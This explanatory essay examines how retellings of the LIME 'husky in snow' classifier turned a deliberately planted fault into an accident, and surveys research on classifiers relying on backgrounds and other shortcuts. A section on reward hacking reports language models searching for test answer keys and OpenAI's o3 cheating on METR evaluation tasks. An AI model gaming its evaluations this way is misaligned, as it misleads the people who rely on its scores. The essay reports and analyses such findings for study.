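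Delzer and Bender use this technique themselves. To compare methods for repairing biased classifiers, they made what they call poisoned versions of several datasets, in which a misleading cue correlates with the label. They state plainly that they planted these faults.

The published summary of Przystalski's talk for software developers lists the snow classifier among "famous failures", alongside Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that began posting abuse after users taught it to.

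### Dog breeds, and snow that marks the husky

The most elaborate version comes from an article by Capgemini, a consulting firm. The article mentions Google's launch of Bard, so it dates from 2023 or later. In this version, data scientists spend weeks training an algorithm to recognise dog breeds, and its accuracy rises from 85 to 95 and then 98 percent. They are "baffled" when it keeps labelling other breeds, including a poodle, a dalmatian and a bulldog, as huskies. Frustrated, they add a way of explaining its decisions and find, to their "collective surprise", that it has been relying on snow and trees instead of the animals.

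Capgemini doesn't name the LIME paper or cite any other source, so this could in principle be a different case, but the husky, the snow and the explanation all point to LIME. Nearly everything else has changed: the story has no wolves, weeks of training replace the 20 photos, and the fault comes as a shock. The 98 percent figure is also hard to explain, because an algorithm that completely ignored the animals could not tell a poodle from a dalmatian unless each breed happened to have its own kind of background.

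*Chihuahua or Muffin?*, an undated post by Aveni, a company that sells AI tools, does point to the original, but as a "2017 paper" from the University of Washington, when it appeared in 2016. In this version, the model had high accuracy at first, but when the researchers looked more closely they found "something odd". The model had learned that snow means husky, and often called a wolf in snow a husky. The classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues built would have called a wolf in snow a wolf.

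In three accounts, by Boozarjomehri, Capgemini and Aveni, the classifier treats snow as evidence of a dog. One possible reason is that people associate huskies with sledges and snow. Another is that anyone who remembers the LIME paper's picture of a husky in snow, but not its caption, "Husky classified as wolf", could easily conclude that snow meant husky. A later slide may have added to the confusion. *Explaining Machine Learning Predictions* (Lakkaraju, Adebayo and Singh, 2020) shows a model that outputs "Siberian Husky" and a user who objects that it relies on incorrect features. The slide's wording doesn't mention snow, so the connection is uncertain.

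### The added details, checked against the paper

| Date | Retelling | Version | Added or changed | What the 2016 paper has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2016 | Ribeiro, interviewed by Data Skeptic | Planned | The team trained the neural network | They trained a logistic regression on the network's early features |
| Nov 2016 | Slides by Ribeiro and colleagues | Planned, by implication | Subjects are "ML experts" | Graduate students |
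| Jun 2017 | Nikolaychuk, quoted in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* | Silent | Dogs stood on grass | No snow behind the huskies |
| Aug 2017 | UCI Applied Innovation | Accident | It "seemed to work—at first" | The researchers built it to fail |
| Late 2017 | Haas, transcript on Amara | Accident | Researchers "had no idea" and rewrote the algorithm | They knew, and LIME changes nothing in the classifier |
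| Spring 2018 | Slides by Singh | Silent | "Only 1 mistake!" | Two mistakes in ten |
| Oct 2018 | Boozarjomehri | Silent | A corgi; snow means dog | Huskies and wolves; snow means wolf |
| 2019 or later | Renkl | Silent | An example of doing well on a test set | No held-out score |
| 2021 | Ayyar and colleagues | Silent | A network trained on a dataset with these classes | 20 hand-picked photos |
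| 2022 | Guestrin | Silent, but a "user study" | Illustrates the limits of test accuracy | No held-out score |
| Oct 2022 | Risser and colleagues | Accident | "Reasonable accuracy"; bias encouraged "inadvertently" | No held-out score; bias encouraged on purpose |
| Jun 2023 | van Busschbach | Planned | Features from a "soft-max" layer | A max-pooling layer |
| 2023 or later | Capgemini | Accident | Many breeds, weeks of training, 98 percent; snow means husky | Two kinds of animal, 20 photos, no score; snow means wolf |
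| 2023 or later | Molnar's *Introduction* | Silent | No loss of performance on the test set | No held-out score |
| Apr 2026 | Delzer and Bender | Silent | Follows a remark about popular datasets | A dataset made for the experiment |
| Undated | Aveni | Accident | A 2017 paper, high accuracy; snow means husky | 2016, no score; snow means wolf |

These accounts came from web searches, so counting them can't show what share of all retellings are wrong. A post that tells the story vividly is easier to find than a paper that describes it correctly in half a sentence.

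The people who still described the fault as planned, however, had all worked closely with the original. Ribeiro had run the experiment. Gwern looked up the paper to check somebody else's version. Van Busschbach presented the experiment as a test of LIME on a classifier trained with biased images. Van Busschbach also had to recreate the bias by hand, so it would have been hard to miss that the original bias was deliberate.

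### How the change could have happened

None of the later writers says where their version came from, so the explanation below is inferred from the wording of their accounts and the order in which they appeared.

The original paper is easy to misread because the parts a hurried reader looks at don't mention that the fault was planned. The abstract mentions help with "identifying why a classifier should not be trusted", and the introduction refers to understanding a neural network's predictions on images. The caption below the husky refers to "a bad model's prediction" without specifying whether the model was bad by accident or by design. Ribeiro and colleagues state their intention outright in a single sentence, on the eighth page. The sentences before it support this by mentioning "hand selected" photos and "an effort to reproduce" a problem that often arises in data collection.

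A picture of a husky in snow, labelled "wolf", fits on one slide, and the audience understands it at once without context. Singh's slides don't reveal the role of the snow at first, probably for a good teaching reason. The subjects of the experiment also saw the predictions before the explanations, so the audience goes through the same experience. That wouldn't work if the speaker began by saying that the team had trained a snow detector. But anyone who copies only the opening slides will think the classifier seemed fine until someone examined how it made its predictions.

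This kind of story needs someone who didn't know that the classifier was detecting snow. In the experiment, that was the subjects, so a retelling that leaves them out has only the researchers to put in their place. Haas's talk fits this well. The eyes and snout he suggested to his audience resemble the guesses Ribeiro had heard from subjects, but in the talk the researchers don't know the answer. This version is very close to the tank story, and some retellers may have remembered the two together.

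Copying would then spread the accident version. Aveni gives the wrong year and reverses the labels, mistakes that checking the paper would have corrected, which suggests that the writer relied on memory or another retelling. The story may also have changed to suit its purpose. Capgemini and Aveni both use it to persuade readers that AI needs explaining, and experts who were baffled until they got an explanation make that case more vividly than experts who built in the fault on purpose.

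There is a simpler explanation for the accounts that don't mention the plan. An author with one sentence to spare may know about it and consider it irrelevant. This could well be true of Ayyar and colleagues or of Delzer and Bender, and it is surely true of Guestrin, who helped write the paper. Their sentences about the snow are accurate but incomplete. A reader who first sees the example there has no reason to suspect a plan, and if they retell it and want to explain why the classifier relied on snow, they will probably say it was an accident.

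## Three views of what the example is worth

The worth of the snow classifier as an example depends on what it is used for. So does the importance of saying that its fault was planned, which many writers leave out. A lecturer may want to warn students about careless data collection, while a researcher may want to know how often classifiers go wrong. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin wanted a classifier with a known fault to test people with.

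### A fair warning, however it arose

Someone who uses the example as a warning can point out that the classifier existed and did rely on snow.

They can also argue that the plan made no difference to the mechanism. A training algorithm receives photos and labels, and no information about why anyone chose them. If a careless student had happened to collect the same 20 photos and trained the same kind of classifier, it would have relied on snow too. (The student might have used one of the network's later layers, though, so the plan may have mattered for more than the photos.)

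Teachers often use invented examples, and this misleads nobody as long as they are open about it. Geirhos and colleagues, for example, explain shortcuts with a story that readers recognize as fiction. Bob learns a history chapter by rote, and in a multiple-choice exam he looks like a better student than Alice, who tries to understand the subject.

In a 1998 version of the tank story, Neil Fraser wrote that it "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter", because it perfectly illustrates the biggest problem with neural networks. A made-up story can illustrate how the problem arises as well as a true one can, but no illustration can support the claim that the problem is the biggest.

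The accident version of the husky story adds the false claim that competent researchers trained a classifier, were satisfied with it and missed the fault. The classifier did exist, but that doesn't make the story a fair warning about researchers.

### Real cases instead of stories

In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern argues that people should stop telling the tank story. Gwern tried to find out whether it happened and found no version that leads back to an original report. The versions disagree about almost everything, including whether the tanks were American, Soviet or made of plywood, and whether someone noticed the mistake within hours or only after the army had tried out the system.

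Gwern's best guess is that the tank story began with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles in about 1963 on a network that detected tanks in photos. Fredkin suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but there is no sign that anyone ever showed this to be true. The network may have been one that Laveen Kanal and colleagues built at the company Philco-Ford. Kanal recalled that it worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports. The group also processed its photos in a way that removed differences in overall brightness, so this network could hardly have made the mistake in the story.

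Gwern then considers whether the story is still worth telling as a useful fiction, and gives several reasons against it:

- A myth doesn't inform students about how common or how serious biased data is.
- Researchers who develop tools for finding such faults need real cases to test them on. Gwern names the developers of LIME as an example.
- The story encourages complacency. The network in it is a toy, and anyone can find the mistake by comparing the photos. Modern networks often work well in practice and then fail in ways that are hard to understand.
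- It distracts from what Gwern considers a worse problem, systems that pursue a badly chosen goal. Better photos would have fixed the tank detector, but no amount of data fixes a wrong goal.

Gwern lists real cases that could replace the snow classifier as an example. In one, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich hired students to photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol, and they worked through one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol in different patterns on different days, and the classifier learned to recognise the bubbles instead of the insects. Dietterich was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book". This was the kind of accident that people take the snow classifier for, and Dietterich reported it himself.

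Gwern makes this argument about the tank story, and applying it to the snow classifier extends it. Nobody has ever found a tank detector with this fault, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues built their classifier, described how they did it and measured how people responded. Their classifier is also a real test case of the kind Gwern wanted LIME's developers to have. Writers can therefore keep using the snow classifier as an example, as long as they mention that the fault was planned.

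Two of the objections still apply when a retelling omits that the fault was planned. A reader who takes the snow classifier for an accident gets a wrong idea of how the fault arose, and perhaps of how common such faults are. The example may also encourage complacency even when told correctly, because snow is about as easy to see as a misleading cue can be. The faint resizing marks that Saleknia and Sabokrou found in web images better show how hard such cues can be to notice.

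### A fault with a known answer

For Ribeiro and colleagues, the example's value lay in its planned fault, which they could check people's answers against. If the fault had been unplanned and a subject had suggested that the classifier was relying on the animals' fur, the evaluators might have had no way of knowing whether the subject was right.

Planting faults has other advantages. Researchers can repeat the experiment with a stronger or weaker cue, or train a classifier without the fault for comparison (which Ribeiro and colleagues did not do). They also don't have to wait for someone to make a mistake and report it.

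Airports test their baggage screeners in a similar way, by sending dummy weapons through the scanners. The share of dummies that the screeners catch is useful to know, but it doesn't show how many passengers carry real weapons. It is also a poor guide to the screeners' performance if real weapons are harder to recognise. Likewise, the snow classifier doesn't show how common such faults are, and people who recognise highlighted snow might still miss a subtler cue.

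### Four claims, one experiment

People cite the snow classifier for at least four claims, and the experiment supports them to very different degrees.

**Shortcuts can occur.** The experiment establishes this, because one example is enough, even a planted one. The claim is modest, though. Ribeiro and colleagues showed that a linear rule can learn to detect snow from 20 hand-picked photos, using a network's early features. A larger network trained on ordinary photos might behave differently.

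**Shortcuts occur often in ordinary training.** The experiment provides no evidence for this because it did not test it. Ribeiro and colleagues do say that artefacts of data collection can "often" produce undesirable correlations that classifiers pick up, but they give this as their reason for running the experiment. The newsgroup posts are better evidence, since Ribeiro and colleagues note that many researchers have "unwittingly published classifiers that would not generalize" on that task.

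**Good test scores hide them.** The experiment provides no evidence for this either, because the researchers reported no held-out score. The newsgroup classifier in the same paper does offer an example of a misleading score.

**Explanations expose a classifier's faults.** Ribeiro and colleagues designed the experiment to test this claim. Many more participants mentioned snow after seeing the explanations, which gives the claim some support, but only for one conspicuous fault and for people trained in machine learning.

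Many retellings use the snow classifier to suggest that such faults are common or that good scores hide them. The experiment provides no evidence for either claim.

### How far one case should change someone's mind

A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters for the claim about frequency whether the fault was planted. Suppose someone is undecided whether ordinary training commonly or rarely produces classifiers that rely on the background, and gives each possibility a probability of 50 percent. Then they hear about a classifier that relies on snow. If $E$ stands for this news, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

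$$\frac{P(\text{common} \mid E)}{P(\text{rare} \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid \text{common})}{P(E \mid \text{rare})} \times \frac{P(\text{common})}{P(\text{rare})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the news if such faults were common divided by its probability if they were rare.

Researchers who want to plant a fault will keep adjusting the photos and features until they have one. They might succeed with a probability of 0.95 whether unplanned faults are common or rare. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the listener should stay at 50 percent. The ratio could be slightly higher, because a fault is easier to plant if classifiers readily pick up on backgrounds. If the probability of success were 0.99 when unplanned faults are common and 0.90 when they are rare, the ratio would be 1.1 and the listener would move to 52 percent.

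An accidental discovery, unlike a planned demonstration, would be evidence that such faults are common. Suppose "common" means that 30 percent of classifiers have the fault, and "rare" means that 3 percent do. If someone inspects one classifier at random and finds the fault, the likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.03, or 10. A listener who thought there was a 50 percent chance that the fault was common should then raise that to 91 percent.

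Someone who believes the accident version could become fairly confident that such faults are common. They may be common, but the true version gives almost no evidence either way.

Even for a real accident, a ratio of 10 is usually too high, because people rarely tell stories about classifiers that turned out to be fine. *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media*, an essay on Gwern's website, makes the same point about news in general, arguing that as the number of people and media outlets grows, rare and extreme events become ever less reliable as evidence of anything, since whatever can happen will happen somewhere.

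Suppose researchers inspect $n$ classifiers, each of which has the fault with probability $p$, independently of the others. If the public hears a story whenever at least one classifier has the fault, the probability of a story is $1 - (1-p)^n$.

| Classifiers inspected | Probability of a story if faults are common | Probability of a story if faults are rare | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new probability for "common" |
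|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 10 | 91% |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 3.7 | 79% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 51% |

If someone inspected 100 classifiers to find a true story about an accident, the story is hardly better evidence that such faults are common than a planted fault would be. Learning that 30 of the 100 had the fault would be overwhelming evidence. Gwern's proposal to replace the snow classifier with the insect bubbles would give students a true story about an accident, but they would still need counts to know how common such accidents are.

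### Lists of recurring failures

The same reasoning applies to an argument about AI in general. A specification failure occurs when a system satisfies the goal its designers wrote down without doing what they wanted. In one experiment, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack blocks and rewarded it for raising the bottom face of a block. The arm learned to knock the block over. DeepMind (2020) describes how easily a designer can leave out a condition, such as requiring the block's top face to end up above its bottom face.

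Such failures, commonly called "reward hacking", have turned up in one generation of AI after another. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives examples ranging from simple agents, such as a boat in a racing game that circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing the course, to the language models of 2026, some of which have searched for the answer keys to their tests. The argument is that a failure that keeps returning even though the techniques have changed probably has a fundamental cause, such as the difficulty of putting what people want into a measurable form.

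The snow classifier doesn't belong on such a list, though it could easily end up there. Geirhos and colleagues treat reward hacking as a kind of shortcut learning, and Rogero notes that reward hacking can occur wherever one measure stands in for another, including in the training of image classifiers. But a failure recurs only if it happens again without anyone arranging it, and Ribeiro and colleagues planted this one. It also wasn't a specification failure for them, since they wanted a classifier that relied on snow and got one.

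The likelihood ratios of independent cases multiply. If five accidents each have a ratio of 2, their combined ratio is 32. A sixth such accident would double this to 64, while a planted fault would leave it at 32.

A defender of the argument can fairly reply that it doesn't depend on any one entry. Rogero doesn't use the snow classifier. The report's image-classification example is a real case, in which a program meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise which hospital they came from.

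*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) is one better-documented collection of stories about programs that evolve by variation and selection. Many of these programs satisfied their designers' criteria in unwanted ways. The researchers involved supplied the stories first-hand and became co-authors. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and called the result a "greatest hits" collection, so it can show that such surprises happen in many laboratories, but not how often.

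Measured rates are more informative than a list of memorable cases because they can show how much the frequency of a behaviour depends on the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for cheating by OpenAI's o3 on programming and research tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on one set of tasks, but in every run on one task from another set. The rates may differ because o3 could see the whole scoring program in the second set. METR may also have missed some cases of cheating.

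It is also possible to argue for a fundamental problem without relying on a list. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a result about an agent that divides a limited amount of effort among several aspects of quality, only some of which the evaluation covers. If the designer gives aspect $i$ a weight of $w_i$ and the evaluation rewards it with a weight of $r_i$, the agent acts as if the weight were

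$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers it,} \\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. The aspects that the evaluation misses lose the largest share of their weight, so the agent puts too little effort into them. The proof holds for every $\lambda$ above zero, but the effect is tiny if $\lambda$ is tiny. Researchers would still have to measure how serious the problem is in practice.

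The reply therefore saves the argument, but people who compile lists still have to check each entry. Even the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, contains passages from retellings of the tank story, including one that calls the story a "famous AI urban myth".

They also need to show that the entries are failures of the same kind. METR says the boat-racing program had no general knowledge of what its designers wanted, so it could not have known that it was cheating. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" every time. Both systems scored well in an unwanted way, but they might need quite different remedies.

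### Where the views part

People who agree on what Ribeiro and colleagues did in 2016 can still disagree about what the example is worth, because they expect different answers to two factual questions.

The harm done by the accident version depends on how often classifiers rely on backgrounds when nobody has arranged the photos. If they often do, someone who believes that version is wrong about one experiment but roughly right about the risk. If such reliance is rare, that person also overestimates the risk, as Gwern feared people would after hearing the tank story.

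The value of the test with the 27 subjects depends on whether explanations help people find a fault that nobody has planted or pointed out to them. If they do, the test was a reasonable guide to what LIME can do in practice. Otherwise, it showed little more than that people recognise snow when most of the rest of the picture is grey.

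## Do classifiers rely on backgrounds when nobody arranges it?

Image classifiers do pick up on backgrounds in ordinary training, but most rely more on the object. People who tell the husky story as an accident usually want to make the stronger point that a classifier can score well while ignoring the thing it is supposed to recognise. That also happens, and the LIME paper contains a real example.

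### An unplanned fault in the same paper

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It scored 94.0 percent on held-out posts but only 57.3 percent on new web pages they had collected, 819 on each subject, where guessing would have scored 50 percent. The classifier relied on words in the posts' headers that nobody had planted there. Deleting the headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often.

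These words account for only part of the drop. The version retrained without many of the misleading words still lost 19.6 points on web pages, against 36.7 for the original, so removing the words eliminated a little under half of the drop. The rest may come from misleading words that the researchers missed, or from the difficulty of a new kind of text, since web pages differ from newsgroup posts in many ways.

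Ribeiro and colleagues used the collection as an example of a problematic dataset, so it doesn't show how common such problems are in ordinary datasets. It also consists of text, so it can't show how image classifiers use backgrounds.

### Objects and backgrounds in ImageNet photos

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured how much classifiers rely on backgrounds in ImageNet photos, which they sorted into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds, insects and vehicles. ImageNet comes with boxes that mark where the object is. To get pictures of the background alone, the researchers covered each box with strips copied from its surroundings. They also cut objects out along their outlines and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photos.

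Networks trained only on backgrounds classified about 40 to 50 percent of pictures correctly, against 11 percent for guessing. A little of this accuracy may have come from the size of the covered box, which gives a rough idea of the object's size. Backgrounds therefore contain useful information, but a network may not need it when the object is also visible. Networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photos classified only 12 to 21 percent of the background-only pictures correctly.

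To find out how much a network depends on the background when the object is visible, Xiao and colleagues defined the background gap:

$$\text{background gap} = A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{random}}$$

Here $A_{\text{same}}$ is the accuracy when each object stands on a background from another photo of its own class, and $A_{\text{random}}$ is the accuracy when the background comes from a class chosen at random. Both sets contain pasted objects, so rough edges should affect them about equally. These are the results for five networks trained on the whole of ImageNet:

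| Accuracy on ImageNet | Background alone | Own-class background | Random-class background | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67.9% | 15.7% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 points |
| 77.2% | 11.9% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 points |
| 77.6% | 17.8% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| 78.5% | 20.7% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 points |
| 80.0% | 20.6% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 points |

The more accurate networks tended to have smaller gaps, though not in strict order, so they were less easily misled by backgrounds. Yet they also tended to be better at classifying images from the background alone.

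The researchers also searched for a worst-case background for each object. For 87.5 percent of the objects, they found one that made a network name the background's class instead. They also report that one network needed the background to classify about 35 percent of the photos correctly. That figure counts photos the network classified correctly when whole but got wrong when the object was placed on a random background, so it includes mistakes caused by the cutting and pasting.

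Newer networks show a similar pattern. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that in tests of 35 models, removing an object's natural surroundings lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points. When the object was removed, the best models still had the right label among their top five guesses for about 40 percent of pictures. The researchers concluded that the models rely mainly on the object and get some help from its surroundings.

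### Huskies, malamutes and the people next to them

Two of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are the Siberian husky and the Alaskan malamute, breeds that look much alike, so classifiers trained on it also offer a close, unplanned counterpart to the snow classifier. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (Herdt and Otero Baguer, 2025) examines how a ResNet-50 network tells the two breeds apart. The researchers collected photos that the network assigned to each breed, found the internal activity that best separated the two groups, and sorted it into six recurring features per breed.

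For each breed on its own, the features were mostly noses, eyes, ears and fur. But when the two breeds were contrasted, three of the six features in favour of "malamute" were dog feet on grass, plain grass, and what looked like the tops of human heads. Most of the features in favour of "husky" were still parts of the dog's head, and none was snow.

To test the effect of human heads, the researchers pasted a person into the lower right corner of 60 photos that the network had labelled "husky". As a control, they covered the same area in black.

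| Version of the 60 photos | Average husky score | Average malamute score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.377 | 0.203 |
| With a person | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| With a black patch | 0.342 | 0.189 |

Covering the corner in black lowered the husky score by 0.035, while adding the person lowered it by 0.112 and raised the malamute score. So the network did use a bystander as evidence about the breed, and on average one bystander was enough to leave the classification undecided. But the researchers cut the person out of a photo that the network had labelled "malamute", so the cutout may have carried over other cues from that photo. They report no similar test for grass.

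Nobody chose ImageNet's photos to produce this bias. It is much milder than the snow classifier's, because the network relies mostly on the dog, and the surroundings matter when the choice is close.

### Models that answer questions about pictures

Much of the recent research concerns vision-language models, which take in a picture together with text. Their developers train them on enormous web collections, so researchers can't simply inspect a small training set for a suspicious pattern. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from mistakes instead:

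1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures from existing tests and got 11,225 wrong.
2. When the researchers asked it to look for misleading cues behind these mistakes, it attributed 1,717 of them to such a cue.
3. Human reviewers agreed in 194 cases.
4. For each of these, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, keeping the right answer the same. The researchers kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models did at least 30 percentage points worse with the cue.

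In one example, a person holds an umbrella in visible sunshine and a model answers that it is raining. None of the 15 models tested got more than 37.9 percent of the 124 original questions right, although guessing would have got 40.7 percent. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored 64 to 85 percent. (They were the models of early 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since.)

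The score is below guessing because Yang and colleagues kept only questions in which a cue had already led a model to a wrong answer. The 124 cases make up about 1 percent of GPT-4o's mistakes and 0.2 percent of all the questions. GPT-4o's own attributions, which are less reliable, would put the share of mistakes at 15 percent. None of these percentages measures how often a model relies on cues, because a model that follows a cue to the right answer makes no mistake and isn't counted.

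Backgrounds are also a minor part of the collection, accounting for at most 35 of its 124 cases. The most prominent thing in the picture distracted the model in 37.1 percent of cases, and an object that often accompanies something else, such as ski poles with skiing, did so in 33.1 percent.

Yang and colleagues then gave two smaller models extra training on generated pictures with misleading cues. A Llama model's score rose from 41.6 to 80.0 percent on kinds of cue not included in this extra training, but fell from 73.4 to 56.8 percent on ordinary questions. The researchers take the drop as a sign that models owe some of their normal performance to shortcuts. The model may instead have learned a new shortcut. Every training picture contained a tempting wrong answer, so avoiding the obvious answer would have worked well in training but badly on ordinary questions.

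Other tests also suggest that these models rely on context, though they don't give a rate. *ORIC* (2025) reports that models recognise objects significantly worse when the scene is misleading, as with a train in an office or a baseball field without a ball. In *Causal-HalBench* (2025), nearly all the models were vulnerable to changes in context, including some newer models that were more vulnerable than older ones.

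### The case that such faults seldom matter

Gwern accepts that classifiers can learn from biased data, but writes in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that this "doesn't seem to be a particularly serious or common problem", since people routinely and successfully use image networks in new settings. If it were, Gwern argues, critics could name plenty of deployed systems that biased data had made useless and would not need to cite a fifty-year-old story about tanks.

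Gwern gives several reasons why a modern network would be unlikely to repeat the tank detector's mistake:

- Developers randomly crop, flip, brighten and recolour the training photos, known as augmentation, so overall brightness stops being a useful cue.
- They usually start from a network pre-trained on a million or more photos from many photographers. No cheap trick works for a thousand categories at once, and the network already has features for recognising objects when it moves on to a small dataset.
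- Routine checks, such as maps of the image regions that influence the output, would give the mistake away.
- A system in use that makes such mistakes produces new counterexamples to train on, so the problem tends to limit itself.

Augmentation works better against brightness than against backgrounds, because snow is still snow after someone flips or brightens the photo.

The evidence on pre-training and varied data is mixed. Xiao and colleagues found gaps of 6 to 14 points in networks trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points in networks trained only on its photos of the nine classes. That fits Gwern's argument. But using sixteen times as many training photos hardly changed the gap, and training on finer categories reduced it by only 2.3 points. They could not explain why the networks trained on all of ImageNet did better.

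*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 public models. The models had to tell city cars from country cars in composite pictures, where the background and a second object, such as a cow, could both point to the wrong answer. Each model's score was its accuracy on the combination where it did worst. This score had almost no correlation with model size (0.05) and a moderate correlation with the amount of training data (0.41). Careful selection of the data also seemed to help, as models trained on one filtered collection averaged 78.7 percent, against 54.1 percent for those trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size.

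So varied, well-chosen data does seem to protect against misleading backgrounds, as Gwern expected, but not reliably. Three models whose ImageNet accuracy differed by at most about two points scored 31.2, 73.6 and 86.4 percent on the hardest combination of cars. Guessing would score 50 percent, so the misleading cues usually led the worst of the three to the wrong answer. A developer choosing among them by ImageNet accuracy would not have seen this difference.

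Gwern's list of real cases supports both sides. In a competition to classify photos of fish, a pre-trained network did extremely well at first but failed on the organisers' validation photos, because it had learned to identify the type of fish from the boat that a photo came from. Pre-training did not prevent the fault, but an ordinary check caught it before anyone relied on the classifier. Gwern notes that testing on standard held-out data caught most of the cases on the list.

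The shortage of known systems ruined by relying on backgrounds is weaker evidence, because companies have little reason to publish such failures. A system that gets somewhat worse in a new place also wouldn't count as ruined, and its users might not notice the change.

### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier that is a good test of Gwern's reasons, because it had several of the protections. The researchers started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet and trained it on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The study used 158,323 images, including some from an Indiana hospital network that the researchers kept for outside testing.

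They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The classifier reached 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the two training sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

The likely reason is that 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent of the NIH images. Anyone who could recognise the hospital could therefore do well without looking at the lungs. Suppose a program gives every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low one. Let $a$ be the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, and $b$ the share of the other images that come from the NIH. If ties count as half, then

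$$\text{AUC} = ab + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[a(1-b) + (1-a)b\bigr] = \frac{a+b}{2}.$$

The published totals give $a \approx 0.91$ and $b \approx 0.80$, for an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues calculated 0.861.

They trained a separate network to recognise the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9 percent of the images from the two training sources. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. The pneumonia classifier's scores fit well with the explanation that it used the same clues, but this does not prove that it did.

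The classifier had also learned something about lungs. Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital is no help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The 0.815 in Indiana is no worse than these. It seems that the shortcut mostly inflated the score on the mixed test set, and that the classifier read X-rays from a new hospital about as well as it had ever read them. (Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885.)

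A stronger shortcut may do more harm. When Zech and colleagues resampled the training data so that Mount Sinai and the NIH had the same pneumonia rate, the model's AUC was 0.739 on the mixed test set and 0.732 in Indiana. When they made pneumonia 99 times as common at Mount Sinai as at the NIH, the mixed score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The margins of error for the two Indiana scores overlap, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

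Pre-training and a large dataset did not prevent the shortcut, and training on data from two hospitals instead of one created it. The ordinary held-out test did not reveal the shortcut because the model scored better on that test by using it. A test at a third hospital exposed it, but many developers would not have access to one. Data from a single hospital can carry the same risk. At Mount Sinai, for example, the emergency department and the wards used different makes of scanner and had different pneumonia rates. The researchers noticed how different the images looked only when they went through them by hand.

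However, this screening task was simulated, so the case does not contradict Gwern's claim that such faults seldom ruin deployed systems. It does weaken the claim that they are self-limiting, because a mistake becomes a useful counterexample only if someone later finds out the right diagnosis and adds it to the training data.

### How much of the performance depends on the cue?

The snow classifier's predictions followed the snow almost entirely. Most of the unplanned cases are milder, and a simple calculation, which does not come from any of the papers, puts them on one scale. Let $A_1$ be a classifier's score when the cue agrees with the label, as it did in training, $A_2$ its score when the cue no longer helps, and $A_0$ the score for guessing. The share of its advantage over guessing that disappears with the cue is

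$$s = \frac{A_1 - A_2}{A_1 - A_0}.$$

A classifier that ignores the cue has a share of 0, and one that uses nothing else has a share of 1.

| Classifier | With the cue | Without its help | Guessing | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rule "snow means wolf" | 95% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Newsgroup posts | 94.0% | 57.3% | 50% | 83% |
| Pneumonia | 0.931 | 0.815 | 0.5 | 27% |
| ImageNet network with the largest gap above | 69.7% | 56.1% | 11.1% | 23% |
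| ImageNet network with the smallest gap above | 82.3% | 76.3% | 11.1% | 8% |

The figures for newsgroups and pneumonia are probably too high, because the new data differed from the old in more than the cue. Even the cleaned newsgroup classifier would get 51 percent. Still, the ImageNet networks clearly depend on the background far less than the snow rule does. They don't ignore the animal, although someone who hears the husky story as an accident might conclude that image classifiers generally do.

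### When the background is fair evidence

Some use of the background is sensible. Xiao and colleagues point out that people use it too, especially when an object is blurred. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) mentions research in which people recognised objects better in coherent scenes.

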